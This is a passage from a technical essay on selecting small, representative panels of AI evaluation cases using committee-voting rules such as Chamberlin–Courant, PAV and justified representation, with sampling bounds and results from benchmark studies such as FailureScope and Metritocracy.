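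Lindeboom and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They used 18 discussions from Polis and 100 synthetic elections, each with 1,000 voters and 400 candidates, and chose committees of eight. Polis users had seen only 18.2% of the statements on average, so the researchers counted missing answers as disapprovals to get complete tables. They then gave their greedy and local-search methods only some of the answers, or changed answers at random.

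| Information available | Score, as a share of the score with a complete and correct table |
|---|---|
| 20 answers per voter on average, all correct | 85–95% |
| All answers, each with a 10% chance of being wrong | 95–97% |
| 20 answers per voter, each with a 10% chance of being wrong | 70–80% |
| 100 answers per voter, each with a 10% chance of being wrong | 85–95% |

In the synthetic elections, 20 answers cover only 5% of a voter's ballot. For a Polis discussion with 1,921 participants and 197 statements, the theoretical formula for local search requires about 711 million sets of 20 questions per person. But in experiments across the Polis data, five sets per person were enough to reach about 95% of the full score on average.

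These voters were fairly easy to represent, however, because they approved about 9% of the candidates on average. A sample of 20 answers would usually contain an approval. A failure that only one case in 1,000 can reveal is much harder to find by sampling.

### Wrong entries

An entry can be wrong because of the run or because of the judgement, and the two need different remedies. If a case triggers a failure in 30% of runs, a single run will miss it 70% of the time and leave a false blank, while five runs will all miss it 17% of the time. One real failure in the five runs is enough for a tick, since an approval means only that the case can reveal the failure. A majority vote over those runs would usually leave a blank. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of the benchmarks it takes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agents' results, record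 one attempt per task. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents in a command-line environment, records five.

For judgements, a majority vote does make sense. If each judgement has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9% of the time. More generally, if each judgement is wrong with probability p, then for U independent judgements

chance of a wrong majority ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(U/2)

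With p = 0.1, this is 0.6^U. To be 95% sure that all 12,000 entries are right, a team needs 0.6^U to be at most 0.05/12,000, which takes 25 judgements per entry, or 300,000 in total.

Lindeboom and colleagues prove that when answers may be wrong, any method that keeps the 63% guarantee needs about nm queries in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, even if each query can depend on earlier answers. The proof uses elections in which most voters approve nobody, so missing a few approvals, which could be anywhere in the table, is enough to change which committees are good.

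For a rare failure, most ticks may be false. If one case in 1,000 can reveal a data leak and 10% of judgements are wrong, the leak column will have about 100 false ticks and probably one true one. Greedy selection makes this worse because it picks cases with many ticks. Among 1,000 cases that reveal nothing, about four would get at least five of the 12 possible ticks by chance.

The team can recheck just the panel instead of the whole table. A panel of ten cases has at most 120 entries, so the team can judge each one several more times, remove any false ticks and select again. For a category as rare as leaks, it is quicker to recheck all the ticks in the column. This doesn't find false blanks, but false ticks are more dangerous because they make the panel look more complete than it is.

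These calculations assume that errors in repeated judgements are independent, but a language model acting as judge may well make the same mistake every time. *OSWorld-Pro* reports that its judges' average accuracy scores differed by no more than 0.6% across three runs, so it ran each judge only once. Such a stable average gives little reason to expect that more runs would remove the errors, although the individual errors may have differed between runs. Different judges, differently worded questions and some human checks are more likely to help.

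### Checking cases only against what the panel misses

Neoh and colleagues reduce the number of entries to check in another way. They start from an identity for the marginal gain of a case c:

marginal gain of c = (share of voters the panel misses) × (share of those voters that c covers)

They call the second factor the rescue rate. In the earlier pool of twelve categories, a panel containing only case C misses five (5, 6, 10, 11 and 12). Case B reveals three of these five, so its rescue rate is 3/5 and its marginal gain is 5/12 × 3/5 = 3/12, or three categories. The first factor is the same for every case the team might add, so the case with the highest rescue rate also has the largest marginal gain.

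If a panel covers ten of the twelve categories and somebody writes a new case, the team only needs to check it against the two uncovered categories to calculate its marginal gain. Its other ten entries in the approval table matter only if the team wants to rebuild the panel from scratch, since the new case might belong to a better combination.

When there are too many voters to check individually, the method draws them at random and keeps those that the current panel misses. It tests the remaining candidates on these voters one at a time and drops any candidate whose rescue rate is clearly too low. When one candidate remains, or the estimates are accurate enough, it adds the best remaining candidate to the panel and starts again.

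The method can use far fewer queries once the panel covers most voters. In Neoh and colleagues' bound, the number of candidate checks for a given difference in marginal gain is proportional to the square of the share of voters the panel misses. If the panel misses 10% of voters, the bound is about a hundredth of its value for an empty panel. But the method then has to draw about ten voters to find each one the panel misses, and check each draw against the panel. In the first round, the panel is empty and misses everyone, so only dropping weak candidates early can reduce the number of queries. In the worst case, the method needs about as many queries as testing every candidate on every sampled voter.

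Dropping weak candidates early has worked well in a related problem, finding the best software agent under a cost limit. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* used successive halving, which tests all the agents on a few tasks, drops the weaker half and repeats. It reached the target on SWE-bench at 6.6% of the cost of running everything. However, it chose one winner rather than a panel of cases that complement one another.

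In Neoh and colleagues' experiments, the candidates were 89 combinations of a language model and a set of instructions, using five models that each specialised in a different language. The voters were 1,976 questions in Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Thai. The methods chose committees using three-quarters of the questions, and the table below gives the share of the remaining questions that at least one committee member answered correctly. The three methods in the middle rows each had about a million look-ups.

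| Method | 3 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible committee | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Greedy selection focused on missed questions | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| Greedy selection with samples spread evenly | 63.9% | 78.7% |
| Best of many random committees | 58.6% | 75.6% |
| Individually best candidates | 56.2% | 65.2% |

The individually best candidates did worst because they overlapped. The top five were all versions of the Japanese model. When Neoh and colleagues removed them from the pool, the best three of the remaining candidates covered more of the questions, about 60%.

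The experiment is good evidence for choosing candidates that complement one another, but not that sampling the table saves work. The training part of the table has only 131,898 entries, so a million look-ups, counting repeated readings of the same entry, is more than seven times as many as reading every entry once. Focusing on missed questions did hardly better than spreading the samples evenly. Neoh and colleagues had already filled in the whole table, which they estimate took 60 to 100 hours on a high-end AI chip, while finding the exact best committees took about five minutes.

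Applying the method to test panels reverses the roles, with recorded failures as the voters and each failure counted as approving the cases that reproduce it. The mathematics still holds because it needs only a yes-or-no table and randomly drawn voters. In Neoh and colleagues' set-up, each new table entry needs a model run, but a test team can run a case once and compare the answer with many recorded failures. Skipping entries therefore saves judgements but may not save any runs.

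### How many recorded failures are enough?

If a team has a very large log, it can draw a random sample of T failures, check every case against them and use the results to choose the panel. For any one panel, the chance that its coverage in the sample differs from its coverage in the whole log by more than α is at most 2e^(−2Tα²). There are C(m, k) ways to choose k cases from m, so the chance that at least one panel is off by more than α is at most 2C(m, k)e^(−2Tα²).

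If no panel is off by more than α, greedy selection loses at most (2 − 1/e) × α to sampling. It loses up to α because the sample may overrate the panel it picks, and up to 0.63 × α because the sample may underrate the best panel. For a total loss of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, Neoh and colleagues therefore show that it is enough to have

T ≥ (2 − 1/e)² / (2ε²) × [ln C(m, k) + ln(2/δ)]

With 100 cases, a panel of ten, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is 133.2 × (30.48 + 3.69), or about 4,550 failures. Checking them against every case takes about 455,000 judgements. The number of failures doesn't depend on the size of the log, and it grows slowly with the size of the pool, so about 7,700 are enough for 1,000 cases. The error has a larger effect, since halving it takes four times as many failures.

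Greedy selection is guaranteed to cover at least 63% of what the best panel covers, minus ten percentage points. If the best panel covers 90% of the log, the guarantee is only about 47%. An exact solver has a much better guarantee with the same sample. It loses at most 2α, or about 12 points, so it covers at least about 78% of the log.

With errors of this size, a panel can easily miss rare failures. It could miss every failure category that makes up less than 1% of the log and still be within ten points of the best panel. A sample of 4,550 also has only about a 37% chance of including a given kind of failure that makes up 0.01% of the log. The team should therefore add known rare but serious failures to the sample by hand and weight them suitably.

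The same formula applies when the log is a sample of the failures that users will meet in future. For a log of 200 failures, with 100 cases and ten places, an exact solver's panel could in the worst case be 58 points below the best on future failures. The team can check a panel with little extra work by choosing it using half the log and scoring it on the other half. With 100 failures held back, the score is within about 14 points of the panel's true coverage, with 95% confidence. This margin is much smaller because it has to hold for only one panel.

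### Fewer samples for justified representation

A team may also want justified representation, which means that whenever at least 1/k of the voters approve the same case, at least one of them approves a case on the panel. Kehne (2026) shows in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* that any panel whose coverage is within 1/k² of the best possible has this property.

To see why, suppose that a panel fails the condition. Then some case outside it would cover at least a share 1/k of voters whom nobody in the panel covers. The panel covers at most 1 − 1/k of the voters, so at least one of its k members is the only cover for no more than (1 − 1/k)/k of them. Replacing that member with the outside case raises coverage by at least

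1/k − (1 − 1/k)/k = 1/k²

so the original panel was at least 1/k² below the best.

For a panel of ten, this means getting within one percentage point of the best coverage. Kehne proves that the number of sampled voters needed has to grow as k⁵ × log m, where k is the panel size and m is the number of cases. Neoh and colleagues' corresponding formula for exact search gives about 683,000 voters for a panel of ten chosen from 100 cases, with 95% confidence.

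Justified representation itself needs fewer voters. Kehne's method achieves it with about k⁴ × log m voters, ignoring further logarithmic factors. The method finds a fairly good panel from a coarse sample, then improves it by swapping large groups of cases, followed by progressively smaller ones. It compares panels using a score that also gives some credit for a voter's second and third approved cases. Kehne also shows that some elections need about k³ voters, so the exact number required is still unknown.

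The new method's bound doesn't help for panels as small as ten. It saves a factor of ten only if we ignore logarithmic factors, and these include the ninth power of log k, which is about 1,800 when k is ten. Relaxing the condition is more promising. If the team protects only groups of at least 12.5% of voters, instead of 10%, the number of samples grows only as about k², again ignoring logarithmic factors.

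### When only total scores are available

Sometimes a team has results only for whole batches of cases. An outside tester might report that a random batch of 30 cases revealed seven kinds of failure, without saying which seven. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proves that such data can be nearly useless for choosing a panel. A method that uses only the total scores of randomly drawn batches cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best possible coverage if the number of batches grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of cases. This is true for every way of drawing the batches at random, even with unlimited computing time.

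In Balkanski and colleagues' construction, the pool contains several groups of cases. In the first group, each case adds failures that the others miss. In the rest, the cases overlap more as more are added. A small random batch contains only a few cases from each group, so the overlap doesn't affect its score. A large batch also contains enough of another kind of case, called masking elements, to cover everything regardless of the overlap. You can therefore never tell from the scores which group is the first one.

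A team can still learn from such data to predict the scores of most new random batches accurately, but the best panel looks nothing like a random batch. The result also holds if the team knows which failures each case reveals but not the failures' weights, for example if a client reports only a total severity score for each batch.

These conditions don't fit most test teams, which can choose what to run next. If a team can get the total score of any set of cases, it can score the current panel with each remaining case added, so ordinary greedy selection works with its usual guarantee.

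It also helps to record which failures each batch of cases reveals, not just how many. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studies random batches with such records. Its method estimates what a case reveals by taking the failures common to every batch that contained it. In the twelve-category pool, a batch of A and E reveals categories 1 to 6 and 11, and a batch of A and D reveals 1 to 8 and 10. The common categories are 1 to 6, exactly those A reveals. But the estimate can include too many categories. If the batches were A with C and A with D, the common categories would be 1 to 8, although A does not reveal 7 or 8.

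The method chooses a panel from these estimates, then tosses a coin to decide whether to return that panel or the first batch in the data. This works because, with enough data, the first batch very probably covers any failures that the estimates wrongly count as covered by the panel. On average, the result covers at least half of what the selection method would guarantee with a correct table. For greedy selection, that is about 32% of the best possible score. If the batches are random sets of exactly k cases, another version gets close to the 63% that greedy selection guarantees with a correct table, but only for fairly large panels, with k at least 48 for a pool of 1,000 cases.

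Chen and colleagues' general guarantee requires that no batch contain more than k cases, that every case have a reasonable chance of appearing, and that the presence of one case not make others more likely to appear. They prove that if any one of these conditions is dropped, no method can guarantee a fixed share of the best score in general. Test teams can easily break the third condition by running related cases together. If two cases always appear in the same batches, the team can't tell which one revealed a failure, so it has to run and grade them separately.

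## Is one case per failure category enough?

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, a failure category adds to the score only once, when the first case that can reveal it joins the panel. But that case may not always reveal the failure, so a model may have the fault and still pass.

Suppose a model that tends to invent sources does so on 30% of the cases that could reveal this fault, and that results are independent across cases. If the panel contains j such cases, the chance that all of them miss the fault is 0.7ʲ.

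| Cases for this category | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 9 | 4% |

*FailureScope* takes at least three tasks from each cluster, which would still miss such a fault about a third of the time. If the fault appears on only 10% of relevant cases, a team needs 29 of them to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. The chance of a miss is higher than these figures suggest when the cases resemble one another. A model may pass or fail nine rewordings of one question together, so testing all nine reveals little more than testing one.

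One case per category can still be sensible for detecting faults. If the model fails the case, the team knows that the fault exists and can use the remaining places for other categories. A pass is much weaker evidence that the fault is absent. One case is useless for measuring a failure rate, because it can only give 0% or 100%. Nine cases would estimate a true rate of 30% with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Getting within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 81 cases.

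### Giving credit for further cases

A team that wants several cases per category can change what the score rewards. Write rᵢ(W) for the number of cases in panel W that can reveal category i, and wᵢ for the category's severity weight. One option is to ask for t cases per category and give credit for each case up to that number:

score(W) = sum, over all categories i, of wᵢ × min(rᵢ(W), t)

With t = 1, this is the ordinary coverage score. Larger values quickly become hard to meet. Nine cases for each of 12 categories requires 108 ticks, so a panel of 20 would reach that total only if its cases revealed at least 5.4 categories each on average.

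Another option replaces the ticks with probabilities. Let p(i, c) be the chance that a model with fault i shows it on case c. Then

score(W) = sum, over all categories i, of wᵢ × [1 − the product of (1 − p(i, c)) over all cases c in W]

The product is the chance that every case misses the fault. With equal weights of 1, the score is the expected number of faults the panel would reveal in a model that had all of them. Suppose two cases each trigger the same fault half the time. Facility location credits only the best match, so it gives the pair a score of 0.5, while this formula gives 0.75. The probabilities are hard to estimate. Three failures in ten runs are compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%. A team that has only ticks can assign the same rough probability to each one.

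The third option is Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which Thiele also proposed in 1895. The first case for a category earns full credit, the second earns half, the third a third, and so on:

score(W) = sum, over all categories i, of wᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/rᵢ(W))

A category with no case in the panel adds nothing.

Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang (2014), in *Finding a Collective Set of Items*, study a family of rules that includes versions of all three. The rules sort each voter's values for the chosen items from best to worst and multiply the j-th best by a weight αⱼ. In one example, six voters score each of six items from 0 to 5, and three items are chosen. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 select items 1, 5 and 6; weights of 2, 1 and 0 select items 1, 2 and 6; and equal weights select items 1, 2 and 3. They also consider a library whose journals may be out on loan, so that each is available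 only with probability p. Each weight is then 1 − p times the previous one, just as it is for test cases that each trigger a fault with probability p.

### How the panel changes

In the earlier pool of five cases and twelve categories, A and B together cover all twelve, while C and D share six of their seven categories. The table gives the scores of several panels, with all weights equal to 1.

| Panel | Coverage | Up to two cases per category | Expected detections if p = 0.3 | PAV |
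|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 12 | 12 | 3.60 | 12 |
| B, C | 10 | 13 | 3.63 | 11.5 |
| C, D | 8 | 14 | 3.66 | 11 |
| A, B, C | 12 | 19 | 5.07 | 15.5 |
| B, C, D | 10 | 18 | 4.97 | 14.7 |
| A, B, E | 12 | 14 | 4.02 | 13 |

A and B already cover every category, so a three-case panel has the same coverage whether its third case is C, D or E. All three new scores rank C and D above E, because adding C or D gives seven categories a second case, while adding E does so for only two.

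When the panel has two places, the new scores select different panels. The score that counts up to two cases per category selects C and D, the same poor panel as ranking cases individually. No category can exceed the limit of two in a panel of two, so this score just adds up the ticks. A team should therefore keep t well below the panel size.

The expected number of detections also slightly favours C and D. They provide two chances to reveal each of six faults, which raises the average number found, but they cannot reveal faults in categories 5, 6, 11 and 12. A and B become the better pair once p exceeds one third. If failures vary randomly from run to run, running each case twice raises the chance of detection from 30% to 51%, which is above that threshold. Repeating the cases doesn't help if the model gives the same answer every time.

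PAV keeps A and B, because a second case for a category is worth only half as much as a first. A team that never wants to give up a new category for repeated coverage can make the later credits smaller still. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, discuss credits of 1, 1/n, 1/n² and so on, where n is the number of voters. With these credits, all the repeated coverage in a panel adds up to less than one newly covered category, so it only breaks ties between panels that cover the same number of categories.

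### Greedy selection keeps its guarantee

The 63% guarantee requires a score that starts at zero, never falls when a case joins the panel, and is submodular, meaning that a new case never adds more to a larger panel than to a smaller one contained in it. All three new scores qualify. Each assigns credits to the first, second, third and later cases in a category, and these credits never increase. The credits are 1, 1, 0, 0, ... when up to two cases count per category; 0.3, 0.21, 0.147, ... for a detection probability of 0.3; and 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... for PAV. As the panel grows, a new case can keep its place or move down each list, so the credit it adds never increases.

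If the probabilities differ between cases, the marginal gain of case c for category i is

wᵢ × p(i, c) × (the chance that the current panel misses i)

The last factor can only shrink as the panel grows, so this score is submodular too. Skowron and colleagues prove the guarantee for every non-increasing list of weights.

Greedy selection needs the credit for partial progress. If a category counted only after it had two cases, no single case would add anything to an empty panel, so the first choice would be arbitrary, as it is when a team maximises the lower of two coverage shares.

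A panel can score well and still have no case for some categories. When the example panel has three places, greedy selection under PAV finds one of the best panels, A, B and C. Under the other two scores, it picks C, D and B. That panel gets 18 of a possible 19 points under one score and 4.97 of 5.07 under the other, but it misses categories 5 and 6.

### Justified representation

Aziz and colleagues introduced justified representation, which requires that whenever at least n/k of the n voters all approve the same case, the panel of k cases includes a case that at least one of them approves. The idea is that each group of that size deserves one of the k places.

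The condition is easy to check by counting the uncovered categories that each case outside the panel can reveal. With all voters weighted equally, this count is the case's marginal gain, and the panel passes if every count is below n/k.

Greedy selection for coverage always passes. Suppose it has finished and some unused case could still add at least n/k categories. That case could have added at least as many in every earlier round, so each of the k chosen cases must have added at least n/k. Together they would have covered all n categories, so the unused case could not add any. The exact Chamberlin–Courant rule also passes because, by Kehne's argument, swapping one case would improve any panel that failed.

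Meeting this condition is only weak evidence that a panel is good. In the example with two places, n/k is 6. The panel of C and D misses four categories, but A, B and E could each add only two of them, well below 6, so this poor panel passes. Kehne describes the condition as a certificate that coverage is approximately optimal locally, whereas the Chamberlin–Courant rule selects the panel with the best coverage overall.

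The difference can be much larger. With 100 categories and ten places, n/k is 10. If no case reveals more than nine categories, every panel meets the condition, even one made of ten copies of a case that reveals nine categories when ten other cases could have covered 90. If each case reveals a single category and there are fewer places than categories, the condition rules out no panel.

But some plausible methods fail it. Suppose there are three places and three categories. One case reveals only the first category, and three others each reveal the second and third. Ranking the cases by how many categories each reveals fills the places with those three and leaves out the first category, although n/k is 1.

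Greedy selection with PAV credits can fail as well. Aziz and colleagues construct an election with 1,199 voters and ten places, in which 120 voters approve the same candidate and no other. This group is just over n/k, so it deserves a representative. But after three rounds, seven other candidates each have a score of 120.5, partly from half credits given by voters who already have a representative, and they take all the remaining places. In a failure log, the neglected group would be 120 recorded failures that only one case could reproduce. Later work showed that this can happen with six or more places. The exact version of PAV always satisfies the condition.

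### When a large group deserves more than one case

Justified representation treats a voter with one approved case the same as a voter with several. Aziz and colleagues illustrate this limitation with an example of 100 voters and three places to fill. Ninety-eight voters approve both a and b, one approves only c, and one approves only d. The best coverage comes from choosing c, d and either a or b, which leaves 98 voters sharing a single approved member.

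PAV chooses a, b and one of the others, which scores 98 × 1.5 + 1 = 148, against 100 for the panel with the widest coverage. This choice follows from extended justified representation, a condition that PAV always satisfies. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters shares at least ℓ approved candidates, at least one voter in the group must approve ℓ or more members of the panel. Here the 98 voters are more than two thirds of the electorate and share two approved candidates, so at least one of them must approve two members of the panel.

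Whether a test team wants this depends on what counts as a voter. The earlier log of 100 failures had five categories, with 60, 25, 12, two and one failures, from wrong arithmetic down to the data leak. Suppose each case reveals one category, every category has plenty of cases, and the panel has ten places. With the recorded failures as voters, PAV gives the five categories seven, two, one, zero and zero places, which leaves no test for leaks. The D'Hondt method, used to allocate seats in many parliaments, gives the same split. With the categories as equal voters, PAV gives each of them two places. The Chamberlin–Courant rule gives each category at least one place in both versions and doesn't determine which categories get the other five.

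Monroe's rule, from 1995, protects large groups in another way. *Monotonicity axioms in approval-based multi-winner voting rules* (2017) contrasts it with the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which lets one member represent any number of voters, whereas Monroe's rule requires each member to represent n/k voters, rounded up or down. Monroe's rule assigns every voter to a member within these limits and elects the committee that leaves the fewest voters with a member they don't approve.

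Under Monroe's rule, each member elected in the election with 98 similar voters can represent only 33 or 34 people. Candidates a, b and c can satisfy 68 voters, while a, c and d can satisfy only 36, so this rule also elects both a and b. When three test cases are chosen to cover the twelve categories, each must represent four. A, B and C can satisfy all twelve, but A, B and E can satisfy only ten, because E can reveal just two of the four assigned to it.

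A parliament has a good reason for such a limit, since its members usually have equal votes. The limit is harder to justify for test cases, because one case can reveal many failures without costing more to run. It makes some sense for long agent tasks, because an agent that fails at the second step may never reach the sixth, where it would have leaked data. A case with eight ticks may therefore not provide eight useful tests in one run. Monroe's rule is also NP-hard to compute. It satisfies justified representation, but *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) reports from earlier work that it fails the extended condition.

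### Protecting the worst-covered category

Every score so far is a sum of credits, so good coverage of many categories can outweigh poor coverage of one. A team that finds this unacceptable can instead maximise the lowest value, such as the number of cases in the category with the fewest, or the chance of detecting the fault most likely to be missed.

Plain greedy selection has no guarantee for this aim. In the twelve-category pool, each case leaves some category uncovered, so all five have a marginal gain of zero in the first round. If greedy selection picks C first, the final pair also scores zero, while A and B together score one. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a positive share of the best score, because it would have to find a panel that covers everything whenever one exists, which is NP-hard. Skowron and colleagues left the version that protects the worst-off voter for future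 research, noting that it seemed even harder than maximising the total in their first attempts.

For a pool of moderate size, an integer program can handle it. To keep the chance of missing each fault at 5% or less, the program needs one condition for every category i:

sum, over all cases c in the panel, of −ln(1 − p(i, c)) ≥ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

Taking logarithms turns the product of the chances into a sum, which the solver can handle. At p = 0.3, each case adds about 0.36 to the sum, so a category still needs nine cases.

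Extra cases also help. If some k cases cover each of n categories t times, greedy selection with the capped score from the first formula can do the same with k × ln(nt) cases, rounded up. The argument is the same as for covering each category once, except that there are nt credits to collect instead of n. For example, if ten cases could cover 12 categories three times each, greedy selection would need at most 36 cases.

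One very difficult category can make this aim unhelpful. Only A reveals category 6 and only B reveals category 12, so no panel from this pool can give every category two cases. Once A and B are in, the lowest value stays at one whatever else the team adds. It is often better to set a minimum for each serious category, based on what the pool can provide, and use the remaining places to maximise an ordinary score.

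### Metritocracy and proportional selection

A panel can also aim to preserve proportions in the whole collection. *Metritocracy*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, applies this aim to choosing a small set from n metrics. A metric is anything that ranks the m models, such as a benchmark task. The metrics serve as both voters and candidates, but they rank the models instead of approving one another.

The first of its two conditions is positional representation, which prevents a selection from ignoring a model's good results. The team chooses a group size g. If a model is among the top r on at least ℓ × g of all the metrics, it must be among the top r on at least ℓ of the selected ones. For every model a and every rank r,

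C(K, r, a) ≥ C(N, r, a)/g, rounded down

N is the full set of metrics, K is the selection, and C is the number of metrics in a set on which model a ranks in the top r. With 100 metrics and g = 10, a model that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least two of the selected metrics. If it is in the top two on 76 metrics, it must be in the top two on at least seven of the selected metrics.

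Finding such a selection turns out to be a coverage problem, which *Metritocracy* solves greedily.

1. For each model, list the metrics from the one that ranks it highest to the one that ranks it lowest.
2. Divide each list into successive groups of g metrics, and ignore any incomplete group at the end.
3. Repeatedly select the metric that belongs to the most uncovered groups, until every group contains a selected metric.

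If a model is in the top r on ℓ × g metrics, the first ℓ groups on its list contain only metrics on which it is in the top r. These groups don't overlap, so covering them all takes at least ℓ different metrics, as the condition requires.

The three steps select at most about (n/g) × (1 + ln m) metrics. As in the earlier pools where many cases could reveal each failure, every pick covers at least a fixed fraction of the remaining groups, here g/n. There are at most m × n/g groups to start with, so no more than n/g remain after (n/g) × ln m picks, and each further pick covers at least one. Every selection needs at least n/g metrics, rounded down, because every model is in the top m on every metric. Some sets of rankings need considerably more, on the order of (n/g) × ln m divided by the logarithm of that quantity, so the bound on the greedy method can't be improved by much.

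Positional representation allows a selection to flatter a model, because it sets no upper limit. The second condition, positional proportionality, limits errors in both directions:

| C(N, r, a)/n − C(K, r, a)/|K| | ≤ ε, for every model a and every rank r

If a model comes first on 20% of all metrics and ε is 0.04, it must come first on between 16% and 24% of the selected ones. If a points system based on ranks, such as the Borda count, gives 1 point for first place and 0 for last, then each model's average score also changes by at most ε.

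Selecting ln(2m)/ε² metrics, where m is the number of models, is always enough, and some rankings need a fixed fraction of that number. The proof shows that metrics drawn at random succeed at least half the time. But the bound is too loose for most collections of this size. With 120 models and ε = 0.2, it gives 137 metrics.

*Metritocracy* compares its methods with three selections already in use: the shorter "Lite" versions of BIG-bench and HELM, which are collections of language-model tests, and the measures Cal Hospital Compare uses to choose hospitals for its patient-safety honour roll.

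| Case study | All metrics | Models or hospitals ranked | Existing selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 141 | 120 | 24 |
| HELM Classic | 34 | 67 | 7 |
| Cal Hospital Compare | 50 | 282 | 12 |

The 120 models in BIG-bench include the same model several times, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. In all three studies, the greedy method found a selection that was smaller than the existing one and met a stricter standard of positional representation (a smaller g). It also needed far fewer metrics than its theoretical bound. An integer program did even better when g was small, although it sometimes reached its ten-minute limit on BIG-bench.

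For positional proportionality, integer programs again found smaller selections with a lower ε in every study. They could also improve an existing selection without discarding any of it. Adding fewer than five measures to the existing 12 hospital measures reduced ε substantially.

These results show that the existing selections are larger than they need to be to preserve these rankings. Their makers may have had other aims, however, and the HELM team never stated that HELM Lite was meant to represent HELM Classic. The comparison also used the same models to choose the metrics and to judge them. *Metritocracy* acknowledges that a selection may work less well for new models and recommends recomputing it periodically.

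Proportional selection keeps information about frequency that coverage selection discards. For example, a team can use a proportional selection to estimate how many of the original metrics rank a model in the top ten. Selecting for coverage only ensures that a given kind of result appears at least once.

Proportional selection gives weaker protection to anything rare. *Metritocracy* extends its first condition to any groups of metrics, such as those in one language or at one level of difficulty. Each group must receive its size divided by g, rounded down. A test team could apply this to evaluation cases by grouping together all the cases that can reveal a given failure category. In the pool of five cases with g = 2, C, D and E together would meet the condition. They miss categories 6 and 12, but each of these can be revealed by only one case, and 1/2 rounds down to zero. Similarly, in a pool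 of 1,000 cases with g = 50, the condition would not require the panel to include the only case that can reveal a data leak. A team that wants proportions without losing such failures can add a constraint to the integer program requiring at least one case for every category.

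## Has selecting for coverage found more kinds of failure?

A coverage score measures how much of the approval table a panel covers, not whether the panel will reveal more kinds of failure than another when a team runs both on a new model. Only an experiment can show that, and nobody seems to have published one on the Chamberlin–Courant rule itself. Neoh and colleagues ran a fairly similar experiment, in which greedy committees did better on new questions than the individually best candidates, but they were choosing models rather than tests. The rest of the evidence comes from methods that partly resemble the rule, and the results are mixed.

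### Quotas for clusters of failures

*FailureScope* has the most similar aim. It started with 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, coding and following instructions, and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models failed. It grouped these into 25 clusters, mostly by which of 18 models failed them and only slightly by their content. Neither ErrorAtlas nor *ProbeLLM* tests whether a panel chosen with its categories reveals more than another panel of the same size.

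The experiment left out one model at a time and rebuilt the clusters from the results of the other 17. It drew a small panel using quotas for the clusters, then ranked the clusters by how often the left-out model failed the panel's tasks in each. It compared this ranking with the one based on all the tasks. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of clusters that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.81 means that about 90% of pairs are in the same order, and a τ of 0.34 means that 67% are.

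| How the tasks were chosen | 10 tasks | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas for clusters | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Quotas for benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Most uncertain results | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| At random | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

With 50 tasks, cluster quotas clearly beat random selection. The 95% confidence interval for τ is 0.68 to 0.94 for cluster quotas and 0.13 to 0.55 for random selection. Their lead over benchmark quotas, which need no clustering, is less certain because the interval for benchmark quotas reaches 0.73. There was hardly any lead at 25 tasks and none at 100. The τ for cluster quotas also fell from 0.81 at 50 tasks to 0.74 at 100, although more tasks should make the result more reliable, so the 0.81 may be partly luck.

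The perfect score for uncertain tasks with a panel of 500 is less impressive than it looks, because a panel that size can include all 417 tasks on which the four leading models disagreed. All four failed the other 836 of the 1,253 tasks.

With the Chamberlin–Courant rule, the 25-task panel would instead have included one task from each of the 25 clusters, because each task belongs to only one cluster. That is the same as dividing the panel equally among the clusters, and *FailureScope* reports that equal division brought τ down to about zero at that size. But τ is a poor measure of what the rule is for, because ranking the clusters requires their failure rates, which can't be measured with one task per cluster. A fairer comparison would count the clusters in which each panel revealed at least one failure.

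The outcome also favours the cluster quotas, because it defines a model's weaknesses using clusters built the same way as those that set the quotas. A ranking of weaknesses by benchmark would probably have favoured benchmark quotas. Leaving out a model stops its answers from shaping the clusters but doesn't remove this advantage. The full quota of three tasks from each of 25 clusters also needs 75 places, so a panel of 50 can't meet it unless the rebuilt lists had fewer clusters.

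The clusters are loose. Their silhouette score, which compares each task's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, is 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, so many tasks must be almost as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. The pattern isn't just chance, though. A repeat of the clustering scored 0.14, and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the models' results scored as high.

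A more basic problem is that many of the failures look like mistakes in running or grading the tests. All four leading models failed 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 453 of the 500 short Python exercises from MBPP. Models of that generation normally get most of both right. These 809 tasks make up almost two-thirds of the pool. Clustering can help expose such mistakes. In a separate set of trial attacks on AI agents, a model acting as judge marked one type of attack as successful in 73% to 100% of runs, although the test environment recorded no network commands. The agents had described the harmful script but had not run it.

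The author works at Patronus AI, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

### A small, varied set of faulty programs

Repeated failures also distort benchmarks that measure how well language models write software tests. A model's tests score higher when they catch more faulty programs. But most faulty programs contain the same few common mistakes, so tests that catch only those can still score well. To avoid this, *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TC-Bench, a benchmark of faulty programs that differ in which tests they fail.

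They start from a yes-or-no table much like an approval table. In one of their small examples, with 1 for a failed test, it looks like this:

| Faulty program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
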